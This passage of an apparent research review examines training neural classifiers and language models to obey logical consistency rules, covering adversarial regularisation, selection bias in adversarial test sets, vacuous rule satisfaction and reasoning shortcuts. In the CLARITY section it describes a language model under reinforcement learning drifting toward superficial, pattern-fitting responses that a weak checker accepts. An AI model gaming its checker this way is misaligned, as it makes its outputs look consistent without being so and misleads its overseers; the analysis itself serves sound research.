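cBiLSTM rose from 51.5% to 92.5% on its own 100 pairs. That gain of 41 points is 79.6% of the starting score, and it appears in the abstract as "up to a 79.6% relative improvement". DAM rose from 47.4% to 83.3%, a relative gain of 75.8%.

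### Why the starting scores were near 50%

The way the sets were made largely determines the starting score. Suppose the correct labels obey rule 2, so that a pair is a contradiction in both orders or in neither. If a classifier calls a pair a contradiction in only one order, at least one of its two answers is wrong. It therefore can't score above 50% on a set made up entirely of such pairs, however accurate it is on other pairs.

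The three classifiers started at 47.4%, 52.1% and 51.5% on their own 100 pairs, about what this argument predicts. (Scores can be slightly above 50% because a high loss doesn't always mean an outright violation, and because hand labels may not be perfectly symmetric.) The argument also explains why ESIM started higher, at 60.8%, on its own 1,000 pairs. On the training set, ESIM labelled about 7.5% of all pairs a contradiction in only one order. At that rate, the whole test set would contain about 750 such pairs, and ESIM would have labelled the other 250 of its 1,000 pairs consistently.

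The relative improvement of 79.6% is therefore measured against a low baseline that the selection created. Ordinary classifiers that were not trained on the rules or used in the selection did far better on the same sentences. On the 1,000 pairs selected with DAM, ordinary ESIM scored 76.9% and DAM scored 51.7%, although ESIM is only one point more accurate than DAM on the full SNLI test set. Adversarial regularisation raised DAM's score to 79.4%, slightly above ordinary ESIM's.

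Some of the gain would probably have appeared after any retraining, because each set contains the pairs on which one particular trained network did worst, and that was partly by chance. One could measure this effect by training a second DAM from a different random start, without the rules, and testing it on the first one's set. Minervini and Riedel published no such comparison.

The cross-model results are the best substitute. On the 1,000-pair sets, DAM gained 27.7 points on the set selected with DAM, but only 9.2 on the set selected with ESIM and 10.7 on the set selected with cBiLSTM. Averaged over all three classifiers, the gain was 23.5 points on a classifier's own set and 10.5 on the sets selected with another, so more than half of the gain disappears. Even the 10.5-point gain is on unusually hard pairs, because the classifiers share weaknesses, and ordinary DAM scored only 60.9% on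 the set selected with ESIM.

Still, selection can't explain all of the improvement, since all 27 scores rose, including the 18 on sets that a different classifier had selected. Training also overturned wrong answers more often than right ones; otherwise, accuracy on these sets would have stayed near 50%.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied the selection effect with 18 language models. They used each model in turn to remove the easy examples from four test sets, including SNLI, and then ranked all 18 on what was left. Almost every model dropped several places when the same pretrained model had done the filtering, except the weakest models, which were already at the bottom. None rose. They recommend against measuring the difficulty of an adversarial test set with the model that helped to build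 it, which is how the bold figures above were obtained.

They also found that the filtering favoured examples on which human annotators disagreed, and more so with stronger models. This is especially worrying for test sets built around contradiction, where the right label can depend on whether two captions describe the same scene. If the 2018 selection also favoured disputed pairs, the scores depend heavily on how two researchers settled the labels of the swapped versions.

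*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) argues that when crowd workers write a test set to defeat a model, absolute scores on it are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". As long as the model makes any errors, someone can collect enough of them to build a test on which it scores zero.

Researchers still select test questions that models get wrong, but they can leave the models used for selection out of the comparison. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) kept a question only if at least one model on a panel had got it wrong at least once. It then evaluated 18 models from outside the panel, 16 of them released after data collection ended. This meant that no model was tested on questions chosen for its own mistakes. Newer models may well share the blind spots of older ones, though, so this doesn't entirely remove the effect of selection.

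### What was new in these tests

The sentences were new, since the pairs came from the part of SNLI that the classifiers hadn't trained on. In two thirds of the comparisons, the model used for selection also differed. The sets otherwise matched the training conditions, testing rules that the training had penalised on captions from the same corpus, with the same three labels. They left out rule 5, transitivity.

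The gains may be narrower still. DAM's 1,000 selected pairs and their swapped versions make 2,000 questions, and DAM answered about 550 more of them correctly after the training. But the selected pairs come from the SNLI test set, and on that entire set DAM gained only about 14 correct answers. Nearly all of the improvement must therefore have come from the swapped versions, unless the training also made DAM get hundreds of other SNLI pairs wrong that it had previously got right. Similarly, cBiLSTM gained about 600 correct answers on its selected and swapped pairs, but only about 13 on the entire SNLI test set.

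Reversed pairs are unusual inputs for these classifiers because ordinary training always puts the photo caption first and the crowd worker's sentence, which is usually shorter, second. Minervini and Riedel noticed that inconsistencies were often correlated with sentence length, and that the classifiers tended to find entailment between a longer sentence and a shorter one. A classifier that relies on such a cue will make mistakes on reversed pairs. Adversarial regularisation exposes the classifier to thousands of them, so it may have learned what reversed SNLI pairs look like, which would help on these tests but much less elsewhere.

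### The same pattern in link prediction

The link predictors of 2017 are a useful comparison because nobody chose their test facts for being ones a model had got wrong. DistMult, like ComplEx, improved mostly on facts that follow from the rules. Its mean reciprocal rank rose from 0.874 to 0.948 on those facts and from 0.313 to 0.330 on the others. On WordNet, the method made no significant difference with the full training data. Minervini and colleagues tried again with only a fifth of the training facts for the relations that the rules predict, and ComplEx's score rose from 0.356 to 0.366.

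They also built small artificial knowledge graphs with 30 entities and 15 relations, in which the training facts contained no evidence of the rules. The model had to tell apart facts that follow from the rules and corrupted versions of those facts. They measured this by the area under the precision-recall curve, on which random guessing would score about 50.

| Rule | ComplEx without rules | ComplEx with adversarial regularisation |
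|---|---|---|
| A relation is symmetric | 45.0 | 90.6 |
| One relation implies another | 60.8 | 85.8 |
| A relation is transitive | 40.9 | 54.8 |
| Two different relations together imply a third | 39.1 | 40.3 |

Training easily taught the model symmetry but had little effect on transitivity, the chain of three relations, even though the test used exactly the rules enforced in training. The 2018 test sets omit transitivity, so they don't show whether sentence classifiers have the same difficulty.

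### Adding labelled examples instead

*AdvEntuRe* (Kang, Khot and colleagues, 2018) used logical rules to write new labelled training examples for DAM, one of the three classifiers above. Its program edits a sentence with a dictionary or a hand-written rule, and the edit determines the label. Replacing "car" with "vehicle" in "A man is driving the car" produces a sentence that the original entails, and inserting "not" produces one that contradicts it. The program also combines labels, so if a premise entails a hypothesis and the hypothesis entails its edited version, it labels the premise as entailing the edited version.

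On SNLI, the effect depended on how much training data DAM had. With 1% of the training set, the rules raised test accuracy from 57.7% to 60.5%. With half of it they added 0.7 points, and with all of it accuracy fell from 84.5% to 84.4%. On SciTail, a set of 27,000 pairs drawn from science questions, accuracy rose by 4.7 points even with all the data. Kang and colleagues also trained a neural network to write harder examples in response to the classifier's mistakes, the part of their method closest to an adversary. On SNLI, combining that network with the rules gave lower accuracy than the rules alone at every amount of data.

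Kang and colleagues tested DAM on the 201 SNLI test pairs that contain a word such as "not", "no" or "never". Choosing pairs by keyword avoids the selection effect, and DAM already scored 76.6% on them. Training with only the rule that inserts "not" raised its accuracy to 82.7%, or about 12 more correct pairs. This gain is smaller than those of Minervini and Riedel but easier to interpret. However, a classifier could have improved simply by associating "not" with contradiction, because the rule never generates an example labelled "entailment" and more than half of the 201 pairs are contradictions. Kang and colleagues don't break the result down by label.

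In *Logic-Guided Data Augmentation and Regularization for Consistent Question Answering*, Asai and Hajishirzi (2020) trained RoBERTa, a more capable successor to BERT, with both labelled examples and a consistency loss. Under their symmetry rule, replacing a word with its opposite should reverse the answer. If the sun appears larger from Mercury than from Earth, it appears smaller from Earth. Their transitivity rule chains causes. If a tsunami makes wood moister, and moister wood weathers more, then a tsunami leads to more weathering. They generated the reversed questions with a list of 64 pairs of opposites and a few templates for adding or removing "not".

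Ordinary accuracy improved more than it had in 2018. On the test set of QuaRel, which has only about 2,000 training questions, it rose from 80.0% to 85.0%, and on WIQA, a larger set of questions about causes and effects, from 77.5% to 78.5%. Asai and Hajishirzi also separated the contributions of the examples and the loss, which the 2018 experiments could not do. These are their results on the development sets:

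| Training | WIQA: accuracy | WIQA: violations | QuaRel: accuracy | QuaRel: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9% | 12.0% | 81.1% | 19.2% |
| With the consistency loss only | 75.8% | 11.4% | not tested | not tested |
| With ordinary paraphrases | 75.2% | 12.3% | 83.3% | 14.5% |
| With examples made by the rules | 76.3% | 6.0% | 84.5% | 13.5% |
| With those examples and the loss | 77.0% | 5.8% | 85.1% | 10.3% |

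On WIQA, the labelled examples halved the violations and the loss added almost nothing. The comparison puts the loss at a slight disadvantage, because on its own it could act only on related questions already in the dataset, while the program created nearly 25,000 new ones. The QuaRel results are less clear-cut. Ordinary paraphrases, which involve no logic, removed about half as many violations as the full method, and adding the loss to the rule-made examples made a real difference.

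They drew their extra examples at random once, before training, instead of searching for violations. They report that this worked at least as well as other ways of choosing the examples. For rules as simple as reversing a question, the adversary may not have been necessary.

Violations fell most on comparison questions from HotpotQA, where ordinary RoBERTa broke the rules in 65.2% of cases. For instance, it gave the same answer when asked which of two plants is native to Asia and which is not. The original training data had no such matched pairs. Adding them cut violations to 6.3%. When the consistency loss was added as well, the rate was slightly higher, at 7.2%.

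## Can a model satisfy a rule without learning it?

A model that violates the rule "if the body holds, the head holds" can fix the violation either by predicting that the head holds or by no longer predicting that the body does. Suppose it predicts that A contradicts B, but that B doesn't contradict A. It can change the second prediction to "contradiction" or withdraw the first. Either may be the right correction. But a model that always withdraws the first ends up satisfying the rule only because it never predicts that the body holds. A model can reach this state, called vacuous satisfaction, without learning anything about how contradiction works.

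### Two ways to lower the loss

Minervini and Riedel's inconsistency loss is p(body) − p(head) whenever the body is the more probable of the two. Its slopes are

$$\frac{\partial J_I}{\partial p(\text{body})} = 1 \qquad \frac{\partial J_I}{\partial p(\text{head})} = -1$$

so lowering the probability of the body by 0.1 reduces the loss exactly as much as raising the probability of the head by 0.1. Take a model that gives contradiction a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.2 in the other. The loss of 0.7 disappears if both probabilities end up at 0.9, if both end up at 0.2, or if they meet halfway at 0.55. Which of these happens depends on the other training examples and on how the network's parameters link the two answers. The loss itself has no preference.

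Van Krieken and colleagues illustrate the choice with the rule that all ravens are black. If an image classifier reports a raven that isn't black, either the object is black or it isn't a raven. Non-black things that aren't ravens far outnumber ravens, so the second correction is right more often. In their experiment with handwritten digits, they hid 99% of the labels during training and used them afterwards to check which corrections were right. Under the Łukasiewicz "if", which has the same slopes as the loss above, 97% of the total push to lower bodies was correct, but only 3% of the total push to raise heads was.

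One way to try to prevent vacuous satisfaction is to stop training from lowering the truth value of a rule's body. The Gödel "if" does this because it only raises the truth value of the head, but it reduced digit accuracy to 90.6%, compared with 95.0% without any rules. Lowering the body is often correct, so a good method has to distinguish those cases from ones where it is just an easy way to satisfy the rule.

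The 97% figure doesn't apply to sentence pairs. The bodies of the digit rules are rarely true. For example, "both of these images are zeros" holds for about one random pair in a hundred. In rule 2, the symmetry of contradiction, the body and the head concern the same two sentences, so neither is more likely to be true than the other.

### What happened to BERT's contradictions

The experiment by Li and colleagues gives the best evidence of whether a sentence classifier learns a rule or only satisfies it, because they published counts of the classifier's answers as well as its violation rates. They trained BERT on the labelled pairs of SNLI and MultiNLI, then trained it again with consistency losses added. To make the comparison fair, they also gave one BERT a second round of training without those losses. The consistency losses used swapped versions of the labelled pairs ("mirrored pairs"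 below), plus 100,000 random pairs and 100,000 random triples of photo captions from MS COCO. Li and colleagues measured violations on a fresh set of 100,000 triples and on pairs taken from them.

Ordinary training left a lot of inconsistency. When BERT labelled a pair a contradiction in at least one order, it gave a different label in the other order about 60% of the time. For an LSTM, an older and weaker model, this rate was slightly lower, at 54%. The rate was 72% with 1% of the labelled data, so more labels helped only a little.

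The consistency losses cut violations sharply. The table shows results with all the labelled data, averaged over three training runs. The last column gives the share of pairs that a model classified as a contradiction in at least one order, calculated by dividing the global rate by the conditional rate.

| Training | SNLI accuracy | MultiNLI accuracy | Symmetry violations, global | Symmetry violations, conditional | Pairs called a contradiction |
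|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, two rounds | 90.3% | 84.0% | 19.3% | 59.7% | 32% |
| With mirrored pairs | 90.3% | 84.1% | 6.2% | 28.1% | 22% |
| With mirrored and random pairs | 90.5% | 84.3% | 1.4% | 26.8% | 5% |
| With mirrored pairs, random pairs and triples | 90.2% | 84.2% | 1.1% | 25.5% | 4% |

Mirrored pairs halved the conditional rate, and the model still called 22% of the test pairs contradictions. Adding random pairs then cut the global rate from 6.2% to 1.4% but hardly changed the conditional rate. Nearly all of the drop in the global rate came from the model answering "contradiction" less often.

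Labels probably explain the difference. The original in a mirrored pair is labelled, and the ordinary loss trains the model to give the labelled answer. The model can then become consistent only by changing its answer on the swapped version. Random pairs have no labels, so the model can become consistent by changing either answer.

For one training run, Li and colleagues also give the model's answers on the 100,000 test pairs in both orders. These are the counts before and after training with all the consistency losses:

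| Answers in the two orders | Ordinary BERT | With all consistency losses |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction in both | 10,712 | 4,025 |
| Contradiction in only one (a violation) | 16,091 | 1,302 |
| Neutral in both | 39,231 | 73,425 |
| Entailment in at least one, no contradiction | 33,966 | 21,248 |

Violations fell about twelvefold, from 16,091 to 1,302, because of two changes whose effects multiply. The number of pairs with at least one "contradiction" fell from 26,803 to 5,327, a factor of five. Among those pairs, the share of violations fell from 60% to 24%, a factor of about 2.5. If the model had become no more consistent on such pairs, and the share had stayed at 60%, the first change alone would have cut violations to about 3,200.

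So the model did learn something about symmetry, but most of the main improvement came from predicting contradiction less often. It also stopped predicting contradiction for many pairs that already satisfied the rule. Ordinary BERT labelled 10,712 pairs a contradiction in both orders, and at least 6,687 of these answers had changed after the training.

### The same thing with three sentences

Li and colleagues report the four transitivity rules separately, which makes the pattern clearer still.

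| Rule | Global rate, before → after | Conditional rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| If A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C | 0.7% → 0.2% | 16.0% → 15.1% |
| If A entails B and B contradicts C, then A contradicts C | 1.8% → 0.2% | 49.6% → 46.5% |
| If A is neutral towards B and B entails C, then A does not contradict C | 1.2% → 0.2% | 9.0% → 1.8% |
| If A is neutral towards B and B contradicts C, then A does not entail C | 1.0% → 0.1% | 9.3% → 4.8% |

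The second rule's global violation rate fell ninefold because the model's answers met both of the rule's conditions less often, in about 0.4% of triples, down from about 3.6%. When the answers did meet both conditions, the model still failed to draw the conclusion 46.5% of the time. The same thing happened with the first rule on a smaller scale.

The last two rules improved in the conditional sense, by factors of five and two. Their heads are negative, requiring only that the model *not* answer "contradiction" or *not* answer "entailment". Answering "neutral" satisfies both, and the model had come to give that answer for 84% of pairs, up from 60%. The two rules that require a definite conclusion better test whether the model had learned to chain its answers, and it had barely improved on those.

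This also shows a weakness in the conditional rate, the intended safeguard against vacuous satisfaction. The rate for the four rules together fell from 15.2% to 4.2%, but this overstates how much the model improved at transitivity, because part of the fall came from a change in the mix of rules. The third rule, the easiest of the four for this model, went from supplying roughly two fifths of the relevant triples to well over half. The conditional rate is therefore most informative when calculated for each rule separately.

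### Were the withdrawn contradictions mistakes?

Li and colleagues noticed the shift towards "neutral" and defend it on the grounds that random captions on the same topic usually have little to do with each other, so most such pairs should be neutral. Accuracy on the labelled test sets hardly moved. They add that these test sets are a poor way to judge the shift, because the three labels are equally common in them, while in the real world unrelated sentences far outnumber entailments and contradictions. The two test sets together have only about 7,000 neutral pairs.

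This defence is reasonable and may be right, since ordinary BERT had learned from balanced data and probably did predict contradiction for far too many pairs of random captions. But nobody labelled the 100,000 test pairs, so the defence can't be checked. It also conflicts with SNLI's convention that both sentences are taken to describe the same photograph. Under that convention, captions of different photographs often do contradict each other, so many of the withdrawn contradiction predictions were right.

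The stable test accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model could keep its answers on the labelled test pairs and still shift to "neutral" on everything else. The test pairs resemble the labelled training pairs, where the ordinary loss kept the model's answers in place. Li and colleagues also chose the weights of the consistency losses by accuracy on labelled development data. Larger weights significantly reduced that accuracy, especially on SNLI, and the researchers suspect that the same push towards "neutral" was the cause. The best weight for random pairs was 0.1 with all the labels but only 0.00001 with 1% of the labels, which fits their warning that without labels everything could drift to "neutral".

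It's less clear why the drift goes in this direction. The symmetry loss is |log p − log p′|, which has a steeper slope for the lower probability. At probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the slope is 5 for raising the lower one and about 1.1 for reducing the higher one. On a single pair, the loss therefore pushes towards predicting more contradiction, yet the model predicted much less of it across the whole dataset. All pairs share the same parameters, and most random pairs were not contradictions to begin with, so giving them all a similarly low probability may have been the easiest way to make the two orders match.

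The drift also makes it harder to tell whether training on one rule helps with another. With mirrored pairs alone, which train only symmetry, the global rate of transitivity violations fell from 3.9% to 2.1% when the model had 1% of the labels, but only from 4.5% to 3.0% when it had all of them. Li and colleagues conclude that training on one kind of consistency might not always benefit another. They also note that the labelled SNLI and MultiNLI pairs, which the mirrored pairs reuse, differ in vocabulary from the unlabelled MS COCO captions. Training directly on transitivity wasn't reliable either. With 1% of the labels, the model trained with all the losses broke the transitivity rules in 2.6% of triples, slightly more than with mirrored pairs alone. Li and colleagues attribute this increase to overfitting.

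### A digit without labels

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, designed a test where the right answer is known and the shortcut is easy to spot. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, but removed the labels from every 6 and added the rule that if an image is a 9 when turned upside down, then it is a 6. Because the network had plenty of labelled 9s, it could recognise an upside-down 6 as a 9 and learn from the rule what a 6 looks like.

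It could also predict that the upside-down image is not a 9, which makes the rule's body false. The next table shows what several methods did, including Semantic Loss, DeepProbLog and DL2, which are earlier methods for training networks with logical rules. The last three columns cover only images of 6s.

| Method | Accuracy on all digits | Rule satisfied | Upside-down 6 not called a 9 | 6 called a 6 |
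|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 89.4% | 27.4% | 27.4% | 0.0% |
| Semantic Loss | 85.5% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepProbLog | 88.0% | 78.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| DL2 | 89.3% | 91.3% | 91.3% | 0.0% |
| Dual variables | 98.8% | 98.9% | 49.7% | 97.7% |

The three earlier methods satisfied the rule for 78% to 97% of the 6s but recognised none of them. Semantic Loss scored almost as high as the method in the last row in the "rule satisfied" column, yet it made the network less accurate than using no rule. The drop in accuracy was greater on USPS, a different set of handwritten digits, where the network was 48.7% accurate with Semantic Loss and 75.4% accurate without the rule.

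### How dual variables work

The remedy rewrites "if P, then Q" as the equivalent "not P, or Q" and gives each half a loss that is zero when that half holds, $S_1$ for "not P" and $S_2$ for "Q". A simple way to combine the losses is to take the smaller one, since only one half needs to hold, but then only that half receives a training signal. Early in training, the network has never seen the label 6 and gives it almost no probability, so "not P", which here means denying the 9, always has the smaller loss.

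Li, Liu and colleagues give each half a weight instead. These weights are the dual variables, and training adjusts them along with the network:

$$S = \min_{0 \le \tau \le 1}\; \big[\, \tau S_1 + (1-\tau)\, S_2 \,\big]$$

The weights start out equal. Suppose the loss for denying the 9 is 0.6 and the loss for answering 6 is 1.0 (these numbers are invented). Using only the smaller loss would give the network no signal to answer 6. With equal weights, the loss is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, and half of the signal goes to each option, so the network starts to learn about 6s before the weights have settled. The labelled 9s also help, because an upside-down 6 looks like a 9, and a network that denies that one is a 9 will tend to get the other wrong.

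They also replace the fixed weight λ between the data loss and the rule loss. Their rule loss is roughly

$$\log \delta + \frac{S^2}{2\delta^2}$$

where δ is a measure of how large the breaches currently are. As training reduces the breaches, δ shrinks and the remaining ones count for more. This avoids having to search for a good λ by hand, as the researchers in the BERT experiment had to.

The method also improved results on three other tasks, one of which has rules similar in form to those for sentences. In that task, a network had to predict the shortest distance between points in a small graph, subject to two rules: the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, and a detour through a third point is never shorter. A network can trivially obey both rules by predicting the same distance for every pair.

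| Method | Mean squared error | Rules satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 8.90 | 43.9% |
| DL2 | 14.21 | 65.3% |
| Dual variables | 7.09 | 69.0% |

DL2 made the predictions much more consistent but much less accurate, while dual variables improved both. On handwritten formulas, where the rule was that two operators such as "+" and "×" can't be adjacent, dual variables raised accuracy from 57.4% to 65.1% when only 2% of the training data had labels. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they raised accuracy by 2 to 15 percentage points, depending on the network.

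However, Li, Liu and colleagues prove that once the weights have settled, the combined cost again equals the smaller of the two costs, and is zero exactly when the rule holds, by either route. The shortcut therefore still brings the rule loss to zero. Dual variables change the path that training takes, which may lead it away from the shortcut, but they don't remove the shortcut as a solution.

A later test is consistent with this worry. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, ran the method on the same task, and it recognised none of the 6s. This is not a fair replication, because their standard set-up was only 5 passes over 10,000 training examples, whereas the original experiment used 60 passes. The weights may not have had time to take effect. Still, a method that goes from 97.7% to zero when the training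 conditions change can't be relied on without checking.

Takemura and Inoue's own method represents the rules as a matrix in which every entry refers to one specific statement, such as "this image is a 6". It recognised 92.3% of the 6s, and 65.6% of the 9s when they hid those instead and reversed the rule. On USPS, the two figures were 42.4% and 19.4%. DeepStochLog, an older system based on probabilistic grammars, did better on the original digits, at 97.7% and 96.2%. No one has yet shown that any of these methods prevents vacuous satisfaction in a sentence classifier.

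### Obeying a rule with the wrong meanings

A model that asserts the body of a rule and draws the conclusion may still have assigned the wrong meanings to the terms in the rule. Takemura and Inoue call this a "cognition shortcut" and distinguish it from the shortcut described so far, which they call a constraint satisfaction shortcut. Most researchers call a cognition shortcut a reasoning shortcut.

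Their example is a network that sees pairs of handwritten digits and learns only from the sums. It sees four combinations:

- 0 + 0 = 0
- 0 + 1 = 1
- 2 + 3 = 5
- 2 + 4 = 6

The first two equations determine how the network must read 0 and 1, but the other two, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6, allow more than one reading of 2, 3 and 4. If the network reads every 2 as a 3, every 3 as a 2 and every 4 as a 3, it computes 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. Reading 2 as 4, 3 as 1 and 4 as 2 also gives correct sums. The network uses every equation in both cases, so it doesn't satisfy the rule vacuously. The best methods recognised about 41% of the digits, roughly what a network gets by recognising only the 0s and 1s.

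Adding the equation 0 + 2 = 2 rules out every reading except the correct one. With it, the NeurASP system rose from 41.1% to 97.4%, and Takemura and Inoue's method rose to 68.3%. Other systems did not improve. Logic Tensor Networks, which uses the same kind of fuzzy logic as the sentence classifiers, stayed at 19.1% even after two further equations. So a complete set of rules is necessary, but a network can still fail to find the one solution they allow.

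A model that has learned the wrong meanings for its concepts can become dangerous when the rules change. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin et al., 2025) describes a self-driving car that learns to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Both conditions have the same consequence, so the car's network could classify pedestrians as red lights and the car would still stop every time. Engineers then add an exception that lets the car go through a red light in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. In an emergency, the network classifies a pedestrian as a red light and detects no pedestrian, so the car drives on. Accuracy on the original task could not have revealed the problem, because the car made no errors on that task.

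The five rules for sentence pairs allow the same kind of mistake. A classifier can satisfy all five by looking only at which words the two sentences contain. It could output "entailment" if the first sentence contains every word of the second, "contradiction" if they have no words in common, and "neutral" otherwise. Rule 1 holds because every sentence contains its own words. Rules 2, 3 and 4 hold because having no words in common is symmetric. Rule 5 holds because if sentence A contains all the words of B, and B contains all the words of C, then A contains all the words of C. This classifier uses all three labels, but it wrongly labels "The dog chased the man" as entailing "The man chased the dog".

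Labelled examples would quickly expose this particular classifier. Reasoning shortcuts arise when the terms in a rule have no labels of their own, and natural language inference has an advantage over the digit sums because its examples are labelled directly for entailment. But on swapped pairs, random captions and other unlabelled text, the consistency loss is the only signal, and it can't distinguish entailment from another relation with the same logical form.

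Adding the right rules helps, but it's easy to choose the wrong ones. Marconato and colleagues consider a network that learns from 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It can get both sums right by reading 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6. Requiring the network to also output whether the first digit is larger than the second rules out that reading, since 3 is larger than 2 but 1 isn't larger than 4. But reading the digits as 1, 4, 3 and 6 gets both the sums and the comparisons right. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that checking whether a set of rules is free of such shortcuts is coNP-complete. It is easy to check that a proposed alternative reading satisfies the rules, but no known method can quickly confirm, for every set of rules, that no such reading exists.

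The most direct remedy is to label the concepts themselves, for example by marking which images contain pedestrians. In the worst case, this requires labels for every combination of concepts, and the number of combinations doubles with each new yes-or-no concept. Remedies that need less labelling include training the network to reconstruct its input, which stops it from treating two different digits as the same but not from swapping them. Marconato and colleagues list four remedies that researchers have tested on BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving scenes, and none prevented all the shortcuts.

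### Rewarding consistent reasoning

When a large language model writes out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning can also contradict the answer. A model might reject option B in its reasoning and then choose it. In *CLARITY*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on multiple-choice questions from a Chinese law exam. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. At first they rewarded only correct final answers. Accuracy rose, but the share of responses in which the reasoning contradicted the answer also rose, from 7% to 31%.

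They then added a penalty for such contradictions. A second copy of the 7B model reads the reasoning and lists the options it supports, and the response loses points if the list doesn't match the final answer. This check requires no legal knowledge, only the ability to understand a sentence such as "Option A is correct".

A model could avoid the penalty by writing reasoning too vague to support any one option. To guard against this, Lin and colleagues penalise responses in which the checker can't find a clear judgement, as well as inconsistent ones. Before they introduce the consistency penalty, they also spend a short first stage rewarding the model for discussing the options one at a time. When they skipped that stage, the responses became much shorter and increasingly dealt with all the options at once, even for questions that needed careful analysis.

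The table gives averages over the law exam and a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The full method also recombines easy questions into harder ones during training.

| Training | Correct answers | Consistent responses | Both correct and consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | 61.1% | 75.3% | 51.4% |
| With the first stage and the consistency penalty | 59.3% | 91.6% | 56.0% |
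| Full method | 61.3% | 91.8% | 58.9% |

The penalty made the reasoning match the answers far more often, but by itself it slightly reduced the number of correct answers. Adding the recombined questions made up that loss. Human experts who read 50 responses from each field rated the full method slightly higher for correctness, at 3.5 out of 5 compared with 3.3.

The quality of the checker mattered greatly. The 7B model caught 94% of the contradictions that a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, had identified. A 1.5B version caught 40%, and training with it led to simpler, more superficial responses that it could easily parse. Lin and colleagues also tried replacing the model with a check that matched fixed text patterns. The responses became shorter and settled into a set format that fitted the patterns. Answer accuracy fell by 11.4%, and performance on questions from outside the training data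 barely improved.

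## Does training on some rules and facts carry over to others?

Training a model to follow a rule might carry over to new facts, new rules, or both. For example, a model trained on examples about albatrosses to follow the rule that all birds are animals might also apply it to magpies. It might also get better at following a different rule, such as never agreeing with both a statement and its negation. There is fairly good evidence for transfer to new facts, as long as they resemble the ones in training. The evidence for transfer to new rules is much weaker, and in one experiment training on one rule nearly eliminated consistency with another.

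### The probability that the answers obey a rule

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, treat a language model as a collection of beliefs. They ask it "Is a daffodil a flower?" and take the probability of "yes" as the strength of that belief. Their penalty, the semantic loss, depends on the probability that several such answers together obey a rule.

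Take the rule that if a daffodil is a flower, then it is mortal. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for the first question and 0.2 for the second (these numbers are invented). There are four possible pairs of answers:

| Flower? | Mortal? | Probability | Obeys the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | yes |
| yes | no | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | no |
| no | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | yes |
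| no | no | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | yes |

The three pairs that obey the rule have a total probability of 0.28, and the loss is −log 0.28, or about 1.27. For any rule α about any number of statements, the loss is

$$L(\alpha) = -\log \sum_{z \text{ obeys } \alpha}\;\; \prod_{j \text{ true in } z} p_j \prod_{j \text{ false in } z} (1-p_j)$$

where $z$ runs over the possible combinations of true and false, and $p_j$ is the model's probability for statement $j$. The number of combinations doubles with each added statement, so the researchers use a program that compiles the rule into a compact network of sums and products. For the rules in their tests, compiling a rule and computing its loss took 2.5 milliseconds.

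For a single implication, the total is $1 - p_1 + p_1p_2$, the same as under the S-Product relaxation. Unlike S-Product, the semantic loss gives "A implies A" its full value of 1, because it counts combinations of truth values and "A implies A" holds in all of them. Two logically equivalent ways of writing a rule therefore always get the same loss.

Some of the earlier problem remains, because the formula multiplies the probabilities as if the answers were independent. It is reasonable for a model to give 0.5 to both a statement and its negation, since the two add up to 1. But two independent answers with those probabilities would contradict each other half the time, so the loss is 0.69. The model can bring the loss to zero only by becoming certain.

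A model can also still satisfy the rule by denying its body, as the network trained with the semantic loss did in the experiment with unlabelled 6s. Calanzone and colleagues prevent this by adding known facts to the rule. If the data state that a daffodil is a flower, the only acceptable pair of answers is yes and yes. The model gives this pair a probability of 0.18, so the loss is 1.71. It can reduce the loss only by raising the probabilities of both answers.

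This works, but the loss is now −log $p_1$ − log $p_2$, which is ordinary cross-entropy on two labelled statements, with one label from the dataset and the other from the rule.

### From seven subjects to 85

The facts came from BeliefBank, a dataset which contains simple statements about animals, plants and objects, as well as 2,224 general implications. The training set has 1,072 facts about seven subjects, and the test set has 12,636 facts about 85 other subjects. The model was Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

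Calanzone and colleagues first trained on the 796 facts that can serve as the condition of a rule and withheld the 276 that appear only as conclusions. They trained one copy of the model on those facts and the rules, using the semantic loss, and another on the facts alone, using ordinary fine-tuning. They then repeated the comparison with random samples drawn from all 1,072 facts. The table shows results on the 85 new subjects. F1 measures accuracy from 0 to 1, and a model that always answers "no" scores 0, which matters because about nine in ten of the facts are false. Consistency is the share of rules that the model's answers satisfy, among those whose condition it labels true.

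| Training facts | Ordinary: F1 | Ordinary: consistency | Semantic loss: F1 | Semantic loss: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 796 conditions | 0.03 | 72% | 0.96 | 99% |
| 5% of all facts (about 54) | 0.72 | 82% | 0.81 | 92% |
| 10% of all facts (about 107) | 0.91 | 90% | 0.89 | 93% |
| 75% of all facts (about 804) | 0.97 | 98% | 0.95 | 98% |

Before any of this training, Macaw had an F1 of 0.81 and a consistency of 83%.

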